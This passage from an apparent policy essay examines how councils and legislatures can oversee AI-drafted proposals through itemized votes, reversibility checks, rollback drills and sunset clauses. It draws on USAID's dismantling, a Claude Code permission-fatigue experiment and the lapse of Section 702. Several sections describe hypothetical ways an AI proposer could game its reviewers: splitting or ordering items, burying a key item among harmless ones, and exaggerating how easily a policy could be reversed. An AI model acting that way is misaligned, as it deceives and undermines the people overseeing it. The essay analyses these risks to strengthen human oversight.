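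Florida's Supreme Court went to the other extreme in 1998, when it rejected a one-sentence initiative that gave patients a right to choose their health care providers free of limits "by law or contract." The court reasoned that the sentence covered two subjects, because a voter might want to stop the government from limiting the choice but still let private parties limit it by contract. As Marshfield objects, it is hard to see what initiative could survive that test, because one can always imagine a voter who would accept only part of it.

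Strict review does sometimes catch provisions that voters would want to know about. Massachusetts requires a measure's parts to have enough "operational relatedness" for a reasonable voter to accept or reject them as one policy. In 2022 its high court threw out an initiative that would have made ride-hailing drivers independent contractors. The initiative also contained vague provisions that apparently limited the companies' liability to people injured by their drivers. A voter could easily have approved the change in drivers' status without noticing the limits on liability.

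The evidence about judges is more discouraging. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen found in 2010 that political inclinations played a "huge, perhaps dominant role" in single-subject decisions, and Marshfield relies heavily on this finding. A judge who dislikes an initiative is more likely to find two subjects in it. Gilbert concluded in 2011 that the law also has some influence. Matsusaka and Hasen's work also suggests that Washington State's looser standard, which requires only a "rational unity" among the parts, produces more predictable rulings. The bias therefore seems to come partly from strict standards, which give judges more to decide.

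Marshfield's case against strict enforcement also draws on 63 debates in state constitutional conventions. In the nineteenth century, legislatures spent much of their time on laws for particular people, companies and towns, and members traded votes to pass them. Delegates wanted the rule to stop those trades, and Marshfield finds nothing in the debates that requires courts to break up every coalition of voters. He would have courts defer to initiatives on general policy and look more closely at those that benefit private or local interests. If a court still thinks a measure should be split, he prefers separate ballot questions to striking down the whole measure. Arizona has a more limited version of this approach, which voids any subject missing from an initiative's title and keeps the rest.

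Marshfield also argues that voters don't need much protection from compound measures. In one study of five California insurance initiatives, which together ran to hundreds of pages, voters who used shortcuts, such as knowing which side an interest group was on, reliably voted in line with their preferences. This finding is less reassuring for AI-drafted ordinances than for initiatives, because it depends on a competitive campaign to supply the shortcuts. Contributions to campaigns on 159 statewide ballot questions in 2024 exceeded $1.3 billion, or about $8 million per question, while nobody campaigned over Kingsland's water fee.

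The record suggests that letting reviewers divide an AI-drafted policy proposal works better than asking a court to do it. Blackburn and Cantwell only had to ask for a vote on the moratorium, without proving that it was a separate subject, and a majority could have voted to keep the section in the bill.

### When every item passes and nobody wanted the result

Separate votes have their own flaw, described in *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998). Suppose the benefits office's AI system proposes three changes, and a board of thirteen votes on each separately. The first lets software decide claims without a caseworker, the second lets software hear the appeals, and the third ends the yearly audit in which people check a sample of decisions. The table lists the members' ballots in that order, with Y for yes and N for no.

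| Ballot | Members |
|---|---|
| NNN | 1 |
| NNY | 1 |
| NYN | 1 |
| YNN | 1 |
| NYY | 3 |
| YNY | 3 |
| YYN | 3 |
| YYY | 0 |

The first change gets one yes from the YNN ballot, three from the YNY ballots and three from the YYN ballots, so it passes 7-6. The other two pass 7-6 in the same way, so the board enacts YYY, the only combination nobody voted for.

This result isn't necessarily bad. If each member judges the three changes independently, nine of the thirteen got their way on two of them. YYY matches 21 of the 39 individual votes, more than any other combination. In 1993 the US House passed both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, though only 18 percent of members voted for both, and there is nothing obviously wrong with that.

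But the members may have non-separable preferences. Suppose the nine who want two of the changes would accept any two, as long as a person still decides claims, hears appeals or audits the results, and all thirteen consider YYY the worst outcome because it leaves no human check. Their ballots would be the same as before, and the board would adopt YYY by majority vote. *A problem with referendums* confirms that voting item by item can produce results this bad when some voters have non-separable preferences, and includes a real example of such a paradox from an internet vote.

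Brams and colleagues give an even stranger example, with four items and eleven voters. Eight voters each want three of the items, with two of the eight objecting to each item, and the other three voters reject everything. Every item passes 6-5, even though nobody voted for all four and the most common ballot rejected all four.

They also looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No ballot matched the combination that won in the county. They acknowledge that this is not very surprising, since 28 propositions allow about 268 million combinations. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a more telling example. The county's voters approved two and rejected the third, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of them had chosen. It ranked fifth out of eight, well behind approving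 all three (26 percent) and rejecting all three (25 percent).

A proposer that knows the reviewers' preferences can therefore gain by splitting a proposal as well as by bundling it. At the benefits office, it would offer the three changes separately, because the board would refuse them as a package. A rule that always requires separate votes prevents bundling but makes splitting easier.

Voting in sequence helps if the board announces each result before the next vote. If the changes to claims and appeals both pass, all thirteen members know that passing the third would remove the last human check, and they vote against it. If either change fails, a check remains whatever happens to the third. In both cases the board avoids YYY. *A problem with referendums* reports that sequential voting and vote trading generally prevent the worst results. It also reports that legislatures manage both better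 than referendums do, because voters at the polls can neither wait for the first result nor bargain with one another.

The order of the votes still matters. If claims and appeals come first, the board may well keep only the audit. A proposer that cares most about ending the audit would put that vote first and let the board keep something else. The reviewers should therefore set the order. The proposer in Ali and colleagues' example also won because of the order of votes, but that proposer could replace a policy that had already passed. Here each item gets one vote and the result stands.

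The board could also hold a final vote between the assembled result and today's rules. In the example, the board would reject YYY 13-0. Legislatures routinely do something like this, as the Senate did when it voted first on the moratorium and then on the bill. A final vote is easy to add, but it only rules out results that a majority likes less than today's rules. Members who find the assembled result slightly better than today's rules would have to accept it, even if they would all prefer another combination.

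To choose among all the combinations, reviewers would have to vote on combinations directly. Giving each member one vote wouldn't settle the benefits case, since three combinations would tie with three votes each. Brams and colleagues suggest approval voting, in which members mark every combination they can accept, or the Borda count, in which they rank the combinations and each earns points based on its rank. Either could break the tie. But Brams and colleagues warn that ranking becomes a burden beyond about eight combinations, the number that three items produce. Ten items would produce 1,024. Somebody could draw up a short list, but that person would have much of the agenda control that the itemized vote was supposed to take away.

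For a small group of connected items, the best compromise is probably a sequence of announced votes followed by a final vote on the result. It needs no special ballot, and reviewers don't have to work out in advance every way the items might affect one another.

### Holding back the popular item

Voting on each item separately protects reviewers only if the items they want come to a vote. A proposer that can no longer combine the night buses and the location records in one plan could ask the council to approve the records first and promise to propose the buses next month. Members who care more about the buses than the records may well agree. They would then be less protected than they were with the bundle, because the proposer might never propose the buses once the records are approved.

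The Senate's version of the AI moratorium put similar pressure on the states. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws, but it would lose federal broadband money. How much money is unclear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives Cantwell's side of the dispute, put the amount at $42 billion, while Inside Privacy described a condition on additional funding only. Either way, the moratorium and the broadband money would have been formally separate decisions, but a state that refused the moratorium would have lost the money tied to it.

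Striking section 40012 didn't end the practice of tying broadband funding to state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that the executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the same broadband program. The president thus imposed, without a vote, a narrower version of a condition that Congress had refused to enact.

An itemized vote changes the form in which a proposal reaches the reviewers, but the proposer still decides what to propose. Reviewers also need a way to put omitted items, such as buses, on the agenda themselves. AI may help, since a council member can now have a bus ordinance drafted in a minute without the transit agency's help. The member would still need the power to force a vote on it, and money for the buses.

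### Too many votes

People who have to approve many things in a row soon stop looking at them. The best recent figures come from Claude Code, an AI system from Anthropic that writes and runs software and can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval.

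Most of the individual commands were probably safe, so the 97 percent doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one that had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

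The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a council deciding on its own city's laws. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers already, so habit would explain only part of the fall. Anthropic also had a reason to publicize the numbers, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, 17 percent is a very poor result for a clearly dangerous command, and it comes from early in a session, before much of a habit could have formed.

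An itemized vote can create the same conditions. If a council divides a 400-page code into 200 items, it gets 200 chances to refuse something, but each item may get less attention than a single vote on the whole code would have. Dividing the code also adds to the reviewers' total workload and gives the proposer another way to use its control of the order. It could place fifty harmless items about signs and parking ahead of the one that matters. The difference between 3 percent and 39 percent suggests that people look more closely at a few larger decisions, although rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a change to it.

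Many American city councils already use a reasonable compromise called the consent calendar, a list of routine items that the council passes in one vote, except for any item a member asks to consider separately. This keeps the number of votes small and lets the reviewers decide which items get their own vote. It wouldn't have helped Greene, who would have needed to find 450 words in 1,037 pages before asking for a separate vote on them. It also wouldn't have done much about Kingsland's $25 annual water fee, which looks like the kind of item that belongs on a consent calendar.

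## Requiring that policies can be reversed

An itemized vote helps reviewers reject terms they recognize as bad. Other terms look fine at the vote but turn out badly, and then it matters whether the reviewers can undo them. A policy is legally reversible if the council that passed it can repeal it, and practically reversible if people can also restore the earlier state of affairs, or something close to it, in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. Nearly every ordinance is already legally reversible, so a requirement is useful only if it covers practical reversibility.

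### What repeal leaves behind

Suppose the benefits office lets software decide all its claims, and three years later the council finds that the software has been turning away people who qualify. The council can repeal the policy in one evening, but the office will need caseworkers the next morning, and the forty it used to have are retired or working elsewhere. New ones take a year to train, and the people who would have trained them have left too.

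The contract with the software supplier may have four years to run, with a fee for ending it early. The office also can't get back what it has already spent. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) treats most business investment as largely irreversible for the same reason. That alone doesn't justify keeping bad software, since the money is gone whatever the council decides. But the software is now cheap to keep running, while going back to caseworkers means paying again for desks, training and record systems.

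Other offices may also have come to depend on the software. If the housing agency and the school meals program take their lists of eligible families directly from it, switching it off stops both. Someone added each connection as a small convenience, probably without asking the council.

People who benefit from a policy will also fight to keep it. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, after promising for seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. But about 20 million people had gained coverage by then, and even a stripped-down repeal failed in the Senate, 51-49. Such resistance may be a sign that a policy works, unlike other obstacles to reversal such as penalty clauses or lost skills. But it may also come from a supplier with good lobbyists, while the people the software wrongly refused are scattered and often don't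 know they qualified.

### The dismantling of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of American foreign aid, mostly stopped operating in 2025 but still existed in law. People were responsible, but any proposer, including an AI system, could follow the same sequence. Congress made USAID an independent agency by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, a temporary presidential power to reorganize it expired in 1999, and Congress has not since authorized any president to abolish, move or consolidate it.

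On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new spending on foreign development aid. A week later, a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group Elon Musk led, arrived at USAID's headquarters. Federal judge Theodore Chuang's opinion in *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (FindLaw) describes what followed. Officials put 58 senior staff on paid leave the day the team arrived. They shut down the agency's website on February 1 and had cut off 2,000 email accounts by February 2. When reporters asked that evening about USAID's future, Trump said of its leaders, "we're getting them out, and then we'll make a decision."

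USAID's headquarters closed on February 3. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to the congressional committees responsible for foreign aid that he intended to begin consulting them. By February 7, the border agency had moved into the building, and officials planned to have 4,244 of USAID's 4,765 direct employees on leave by midnight. Putting someone on paid leave or closing a building for a day is easy to reverse. Within two weeks, such steps had together closed the headquarters and put 2,140 people, about 45 percent of the direct employees, on leave before a court stepped in.

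Three groups went to court. The employees' unions sued on February 6, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked further suspensions the next day. On February 21 he declined to extend the block because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, the unions had not shown irreparable harm and many of their claims belonged in the separate procedures for federal employment disputes. USAID then dismissed most of its staff, according to Public Citizen's *American Foreign Service Ass'n v. Trump*, an account by lawyers for the unions. Nichols dismissed the whole case on July 25 for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court heard the unions' appeal in April 2026, and it was still pending that summer.

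The unions got so little partly because the test of irreparable harm looks at what the plaintiffs stand to lose, and an employee who loses a salary can receive back pay later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a loss as irreparable when people cannot restore the earlier state. The agency's loss of nearly all its staff fits that description much better than an employee's lost wages do, but the agency was not a plaintiff.

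A group of anonymous employees had more success, but only for ten days. On March 18 Chuang found that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution by depriving Congress of its authority to decide "whether, when, and how" to close the agency (Michigan Public, 2025). He ordered officials to restore employees' computer access and, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge orders DOGE to stop efforts to dismantle USAID*, to take steps that would let USAID move back into its headquarters if the employees eventually won. This was a kind of reversibility requirement, though it came late and didn't restore the jobs of people the agency had already dismissed. The Fourth Circuit suspended the order on March 28 in *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (2025). One of the judges wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional," PBS reported, and the court suggested that the employees' separation-of-powers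 complaint was really against the administration, not DOGE. The case went on without the order, and in February 2026 Chuang was still trying to get Musk's testimony, as Bravender (2026) reported in *Judge orders Musk deposition over DOGE's agency takedown*.

On the day of the Fourth Circuit's order, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar. CSIS's *What Has Happened to U.S. Government Capabilities for International Humanitarian Assistance*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that American responders used to reach such disasters within a day or two. This time the U.S. government took more than three days to announce a team. It sent three people, who learned by email after they arrived that they were losing their jobs.

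The third lawsuit came from organizations that relied on aid grants, and delay alone caused much of the harm to them. On August 13, 2025, in *Global Health Council v. Trump*, two of three D.C. Circuit judges ruled that the grantees had no legal basis for their suit. The ruling left open whether the freeze was constitutional (Miolene, 2025, *US appeals court backs Trump in fight over foreign aid freeze*). About $12 billion of the $30 billion in dispute would expire after September 30 unless the government at least committed to plans for it (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Loses Latest Legal Round Over Billions in Foreign Aid*). In late September the Supreme Court let the administration hold back aid past that date. A year later, after some of the money had expired, a judge allowed 15 claims over canceled grants and contracts to proceed (Law360, *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign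 Aid*).

USAID still exists in law, but Devex's *The alternate realities of US foreign aid* described a plan to cut the agency's workforce from more than 10,000 to 32, who would close out what remained. By July 2025, its humanitarian bureau had shrunk from more than 1,000 people to about 50, working inside the State Department. According to CSIS, the department has no equivalent of USAID's skills and systems. It has begun some rebuilding, and *State Department scrambles to rebuild foreign aid workforce* (Miolene, 2025) quoted a former employee who recognized one of the new vacancies: "Oh look the job I was RIFed from," meaning laid off. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID's Size* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the department was setting up a disaster bureau with just over 200 direct employees, about a third of USAID's comparable staff.

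People disagree about whether to restore USAID. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Year Without USAID and What Comes Next*, Andrew Natsios, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2006, most regretted losing systems that few outsiders knew about, such as a supply chain through which UN agencies and foreign health ministries also bought medicines. Mark Dybul, who once led the US program against AIDS abroad, replied that many countries had hated those systems and were relieved to get control of their own. A writer for AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, argued that USAID had too few supporters among Americans and in Congress to defend itself, and questioned whether to recreate an agency that vulnerable. Unlike people with new health insurance, most of those who benefited from USAID couldn't vote in American elections.

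None of this makes restoration easier for those who do want it. If the unions win their appeal, a court could confirm that officials acted unlawfully, but it couldn't bring back 60 overseas missions and the local staff who worked in them.

### What the ability to reverse is worth

Economists showed in the 1970s that keeping a decision reversible has a calculable value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. For instance, officials who preserve a redwood forest this year can still cut it down next year, but they can't undo the cutting. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, they should count the lost option as a cost of cutting now. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

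Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Suppose, for example, that the benefits office's software is worth +10 in each period if it works and −12 if it doesn't, and that refusing it is worth 0. It has a 0.6 chance of working, there are two periods, and everyone knows after the first whether it works.

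| Choice | If it works (0.6) | If it doesn't (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, no way back | 20 | −24 | 2.4 |
| Adopt, fully reversible | 20 | −12 | 7.2 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Being able to reverse the decision adds 4.8, because it gives the office a 0.4 probability of avoiding a second bad period, which would lose 12. A planner who used averages, as in Henry's proof, would treat the software as a sure gain of 1.2 per period. The planner would then value adopting at once at 2.4 and waiting at only 1.2, although waiting is really worth 6.

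Reversal may also fail. If it succeeds with probability *q*, the policy is worth 2.4 + 4.8*q*. Suppose that staying reversible costs 2, perhaps to keep some caseworkers on the payroll. The council should pay only if 4.8*q* is more than 2, so *q* has to be above about 0.42. If *q* were 0.3, the council would spend 2 for an expected gain of 1.44. A requirement that leaves reversal unlikely to succeed can therefore be worse than no requirement.

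The figure for waiting applies only if the council can learn whether the software works without using it, for instance by watching another city. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumed it. Under this assumption, adopting the software is better than waiting only if *q* is above 0.75, and if staying reversible costs 2, waiting is better even when reversal is certain to succeed. But if nobody can find out without trying the software, a council that waits learns nothing, and its choice is then worth only 1.2. Reversibility therefore matters most for untried policies whose effects people can learn only by adopting them.

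The same arithmetic gives a proposer a reason to exaggerate *q*. If the chance that the software works were 0.5 instead of 0.6, adopting it would be worth −2 if irreversible and +4 if fully reversible. The council should refuse unless *q* is above one third. The proposer could then win approval just by saying that the policy can always be repealed, if the council believes that repeal would restore the old office.

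### Checking that a policy can be undone

Someone other than the proposer therefore has to estimate *q*, and the most direct way is to try going back. Many hospitals hold "downtime" drills, in which staff treat patients using paper records as if the computers had failed. The benefits office could hold a similar rollback drill, with one district deciding its claims without the software for a week each year. The proposer shouldn't choose the district or the week. The council would see how long the change took and how many families were paid late. The drill will make a full rollback look easier than it would be, because one district can borrow experienced caseworkers from the others.

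Keeping the old system running costs more but makes reversal more certain. When the Federal Communications Commission let American television stations adopt a new broadcast format in 2017, it generally required them to keep transmitting in the old one, so existing sets still worked. In 2016, by contrast, Canada's government cut hundreds of experienced pay advisers and moved its employees to new pay software called Phoenix. Phoenix paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing, and the government had no working old system to return to.

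An office can also keep the people and skills without keeping everything running. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 but maintained its Nevada test site and set a target for how quickly it could resume testing, which for many years was 24 to 36 months. A target in months is much easier to check than a promise that something is reversible. But staff who never do the work will slowly forget it. If caseworkers kept deciding one claim in ten, they would stay in practice, and the council could compare their decisions with the software's.

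Requiring a deposit from the software supplier makes sense for damage that money can repair, though it could not bring back experienced caseworkers who have retired. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before mining, large enough to restore the land if they fail to do so. Some states accepted a large company's financial strength in place of a deposit, and several such companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The supplier should therefore put up actual money, and the council should hold it where it can't be absorbed into next year's budget.

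Some policies will fail any test of reversibility, and reviewers can require a stricter vote for them. Since 1972, Massachusetts has required a two-thirds vote of both houses before land the public acquired for conservation can be used for something else. It is hard to decide which policies need the stricter vote, since a proposer will naturally describe its own as reversible. The stricter vote could apply by default to any large policy that hasn't passed a rollback drill. A drill can't take place before the policy is in effect, so the council might first approve a trial by ordinary majority, keeping the old system running, and then require a two-thirds vote to shut the old system down.

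US environmental law already requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that courts have required this analysis before the commitments are made. In a 2000 case he cites, an appeals court rejected officials' assessment of whale hunting by the Makah tribe because they had signed an agreement to support the hunt before assessing it. A similar rule for AI-drafted policy would catch some cases where officials commit to a policy before assessing whether it can be reversed.

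Most policies need few special provisions for reversal. Kingsland, for example, could refund its $25 water fee. Even with the software, the council has to pay to keep the option of reversing its decision only until it knows whether the software works. However, the proposer will want to announce success as early as possible.

### When refusing is irreversible too

Delaying a policy to make sure it can be reversed can itself cause irreversible harm. Suppose an AI system drafts a plan to replace a city's lead water pipes, and the council delays it for a year to make sure the replacement can be undone. The council keeps the option of restoring the lead pipes, which it would have no reason to do, while children drink the water for another year and may suffer permanent brain damage from the lead.

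Sunstein takes this objection seriously. He observes that every decision is irreversible in one sense, because time only moves forward. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can't spend that afternoon working. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how people describe it, and a useful definition has to be narrower. People often mean that restoring the earlier state would be impossible or extremely difficult within the time that matters. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and it doesn't by itself justify special precautions, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. Economists call a decision irreversible when the money spent on it can't be recovered. Sunstein also considers the loss of unique things, such as a species. Compensation doesn't replace these, so a deposit would be the wrong safeguard.

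On any of these definitions, acting and waiting can both be irreversible. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which favors cutting emissions early. But the money spent on cuts can't be recovered either, and the cuts may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which has lasting risks. He concludes that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and he thinks the case for acting on climate change is stronger.

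A requirement that applies only to new policies therefore favors whatever is already in place. The council can correct for this by also asking what the city would lose by refusing or delaying a policy, and whether it could recover the loss. With lead pipes, doctors can confirm that delay does permanent harm. But a proposer can easily claim that any delay would do permanent harm, and the council may not be able to tell when the claim is false.

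Some policies also work only because they are hard to reverse. A pension that the council can cancel in any year is worth much less to a 30-year-old employee than one it can't, and a company won't build a plant that takes twenty years to pay off if it expects the rules to change in two. If every policy had to be easy to reverse, governments could hardly make promises that people can rely on.

Requiring a two-thirds vote for irreversible policies handles these cases better than banning such policies would. Replacing the lead pipes would probably pass easily, and a pension plan might too. But a minority slightly larger than a third could block a pipe replacement that most of the council wants, and children would keep drinking the water during the delay.

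## Sunset clauses

Even when undoing a policy would cause little disruption, someone has to propose repealing it and win a vote. A sunset clause makes both steps unnecessary. From the date it sets, the reversion point is the absence of the policy, so the policy ends if no one acts.

This matters most where several bodies have to agree. A US federal law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose the House turns against a surveillance program that the Senate and the president still support. The program continues if its law is permanent, because the House can't repeal it alone, but ends if the law has a sunset clause, because the Senate and the president can't renew it without the House. Likewise, a council that splits 4-4 over the benefits office's software would keep the software under a permanent policy and lose it under an expiring one.

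Reviewers who want to keep a policy still need someone to propose its renewal, and a proposer who controls the agenda can decline.

### Designing the deadline

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that sunset terms in American states typically run from four to twelve years. A shorter term limits the damage from a bad policy, but only if the reviews stay careful. Suppose a policy comes up for review every *k* years and each review has the same chance, *p*, of ending it if it is bad. A bad policy then lasts *k*/*p* years on average. With a four-year term and a chance of one half, that is eight years. A two-year term would cut the average to four years, but if rushed reviews lowered the chance to one quarter, the average would return to eight and the council would do twice the work. Real councils may do worse than this, because members who have already voted to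 renew a policy have that vote to defend.

Somebody also has to find out whether the policy worked. In most states, auditors or legislative staff do this by interviewing board members and people in the profession, reading complaints and checking the accounts. A review can take several hundred to several thousand hours. An AI system could do much of it faster, but a council shouldn't let the system that drafted a policy evaluate it.

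*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a "conditional" sunset, under which a law ends unless an evaluation finds that it works. In one version, a good evaluation only allows the legislature to vote on renewal. In another, it renews the law automatically. The second version is a poor fit for AI-drafted policy, because whoever writes the evaluation decides whether the law continues, and human legislators lose their vote just when they have a record to judge.

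The clause should also require a separate vote on renewal, since otherwise the proposer can put the renewal inside a larger bill. A council may reasonably want a short extension, such as six weeks, to finish a review, but an extension keeps the policy in force without a decision, and nothing stops the council from granting another. A limit of one extension would help, but a legislature can usually override its own earlier rules, so the limit is firm only if it is written into something the legislature can't easily change, such as a city charter.

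### How often policies expire

Most of the evidence comes from state agencies and licensing boards. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had sunset reviews by 1982. The best-known system is in Texas, where a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most agencies about every twelve years. Its staff publishes a report, the commission makes recommendations, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

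Baugus and Bose collected 505 reviews from eleven states, most between 2005 and 2014. The legislatures ended 104 (21 percent) of the boards and laws under review.

| State | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Alaska | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Six other states | 59 | 5 | 8% |

Ohio reviews an unusual number of small boards and temporary committees, which are easy to close. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent.

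A low share doesn't prove that legislatures renew agencies without examining them, because most of the agencies may have deserved to continue. Many also changed in the process. In a small sample of reports that Baugus and Bose admit is unscientific, seven of fifteen ended in renewal with significant changes and five in renewal without them. Maryland, for example, abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, and gave the work to a committee of the state nursing board.

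The effect of sunset laws on spending is uncertain. A Nevada study estimated that Texas saved $784 million over 27 years on reviews that cost $29 million, about $27 for every dollar. But Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Baugus and Bose suggest that both findings can be right if wasteful states were the most likely to adopt the laws and then became about as efficient as the others. Texas might also have found some of its savings without the reviews.

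Underhill and Ayres cite a survey, published by Richard Kearney in 1990, which found that twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews. The reasons included the time and money the reviews took, heavy lobbying by the groups affected, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. By 2010, five states had repealed their sunset laws altogether, and Florida followed in 2011.

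There is less evidence about temporary policies than about agencies. BarSimanTov (2018) observed in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* that theorists had written a great deal about temporary laws but that few people had studied how legislatures use them.

At its worst, renewal becomes a formality. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times. The official who uses the emergency powers also renews them, without needing anyone else's vote. A benefits office that could renew its own software policy by posting a notice would probably keep renewing it too.

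### An expiry date as a selling point

A sunset clause can also make a proposal easier to pass. People who dislike the proposal may accept it if they expect another chance to defeat it. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel tested this idea on a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). Underhill and Ayres report that about 31 percent of the bills had some kind of time limit, and 13 percent of those passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills. Fagan and Bilgel estimated from their model that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passage by about 60 percent.

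That figure needs caution because Congress funds the government through temporary bills that it has to pass in some form, so some temporary bills would pass for reasons unrelated to compromise. The model also assumes that sunset clauses make laws easier to enact, and it doesn't show whose minds they change.

Underhill and Ayres therefore ran an experiment in the fall of 2019. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about a proposed law on either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and had no sunset clause, an ordinary one or a conditional one. Participants then rated their support for the law.

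Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side makes a concession that the other doesn't return. They offer several speculative explanations, including that liberals may have cared more about these laws' goals. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so legislators might behave differently.

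A sunset clause made liberals more confident that a future Congress would change a conservative law if the law didn't work. The states' renewal figures only modestly support that confidence. This matters for AI-drafted policy because a proposer that knows how rarely policies expire could add a sunset clause to win over doubtful reviewers while giving up very little.

Many of the individual tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. The expiry dates held the law's projected ten-year cost to $1.5 trillion, compared with $2.2 trillion without them. Budget watchdogs predicted that Congress would extend the cuts, and in 2025 it made most of them permanent.

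### Deadlines that attract riders

The 2025 bill that made the 2017 tax cuts permanent also carried the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The tax cuts' sunset clause helped create the opportunity for this rider, because Republican leaders had to pass something before the cuts expired. That made the bill a good place to put a measure that might have failed alone.

Something similar happened in Texas in 2017. Five licensing boards, including the one for doctors, were due to expire. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who controls the state senate's agenda, held back the bill to continue them to get action on property taxes and on a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session. The legislature renewed the boards, but the bathroom bill failed. The expiry date gave Patrick leverage even though few people in the dispute wanted to stop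 licensing doctors.

Ali and colleagues' model showed that a deadline everyone knows in advance can help a proposer even without a rider. The separate vote on renewal removes the easiest way to attach a rider, but it wouldn't have stopped Patrick, who only had to delay the vote.

### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. Congress created the power in 2008 with a sunset clause and renewed it several times. The 2024 renewal lasted two years. CyberScoop reported that supporters of that renewal counted 56 changes in it, made after abuses that included hundreds of thousands of improper searches.

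When the power came up for renewal in April 2026, the Trump administration wanted to extend it unchanged, but a bipartisan group insisted on a warrant requirement. After a late-night standoff, Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Another short extension carried it to June 12.

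In late April the House passed a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement and attached a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. The ban's supporters regard such a currency as a surveillance tool, but the ban has nothing to do with foreign intelligence. The bill stalled in the Senate. On June 5, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension in a procedural vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11, the House rejected a further short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The next day the power expired for the first time since 2008.

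The sunset clause therefore had more effect here than in most state reviews. It forced Congress to vote repeatedly and let opponents who could never have repealed Section 702 block its renewal. But many of the votes were about President Trump's decision to put Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, temporarily in charge of the intelligence agencies. Democrats said in June that they could support renewal once the Senate confirmed a permanent director. Because their refusal was partly a protest against an appointment, it is weaker evidence of their views on the surveillance than it seems.

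Refusing renewal also had unusually little immediate effect, because the collection didn't stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that "roughly 65 percent" of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the authority. But a special court approves the program for a year at a time and had done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the statute, court orders already in force continue until they expire. The agencies can therefore go on collecting until March 17, 2027. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, told members before the vote that they could refuse without ending the surveillance.

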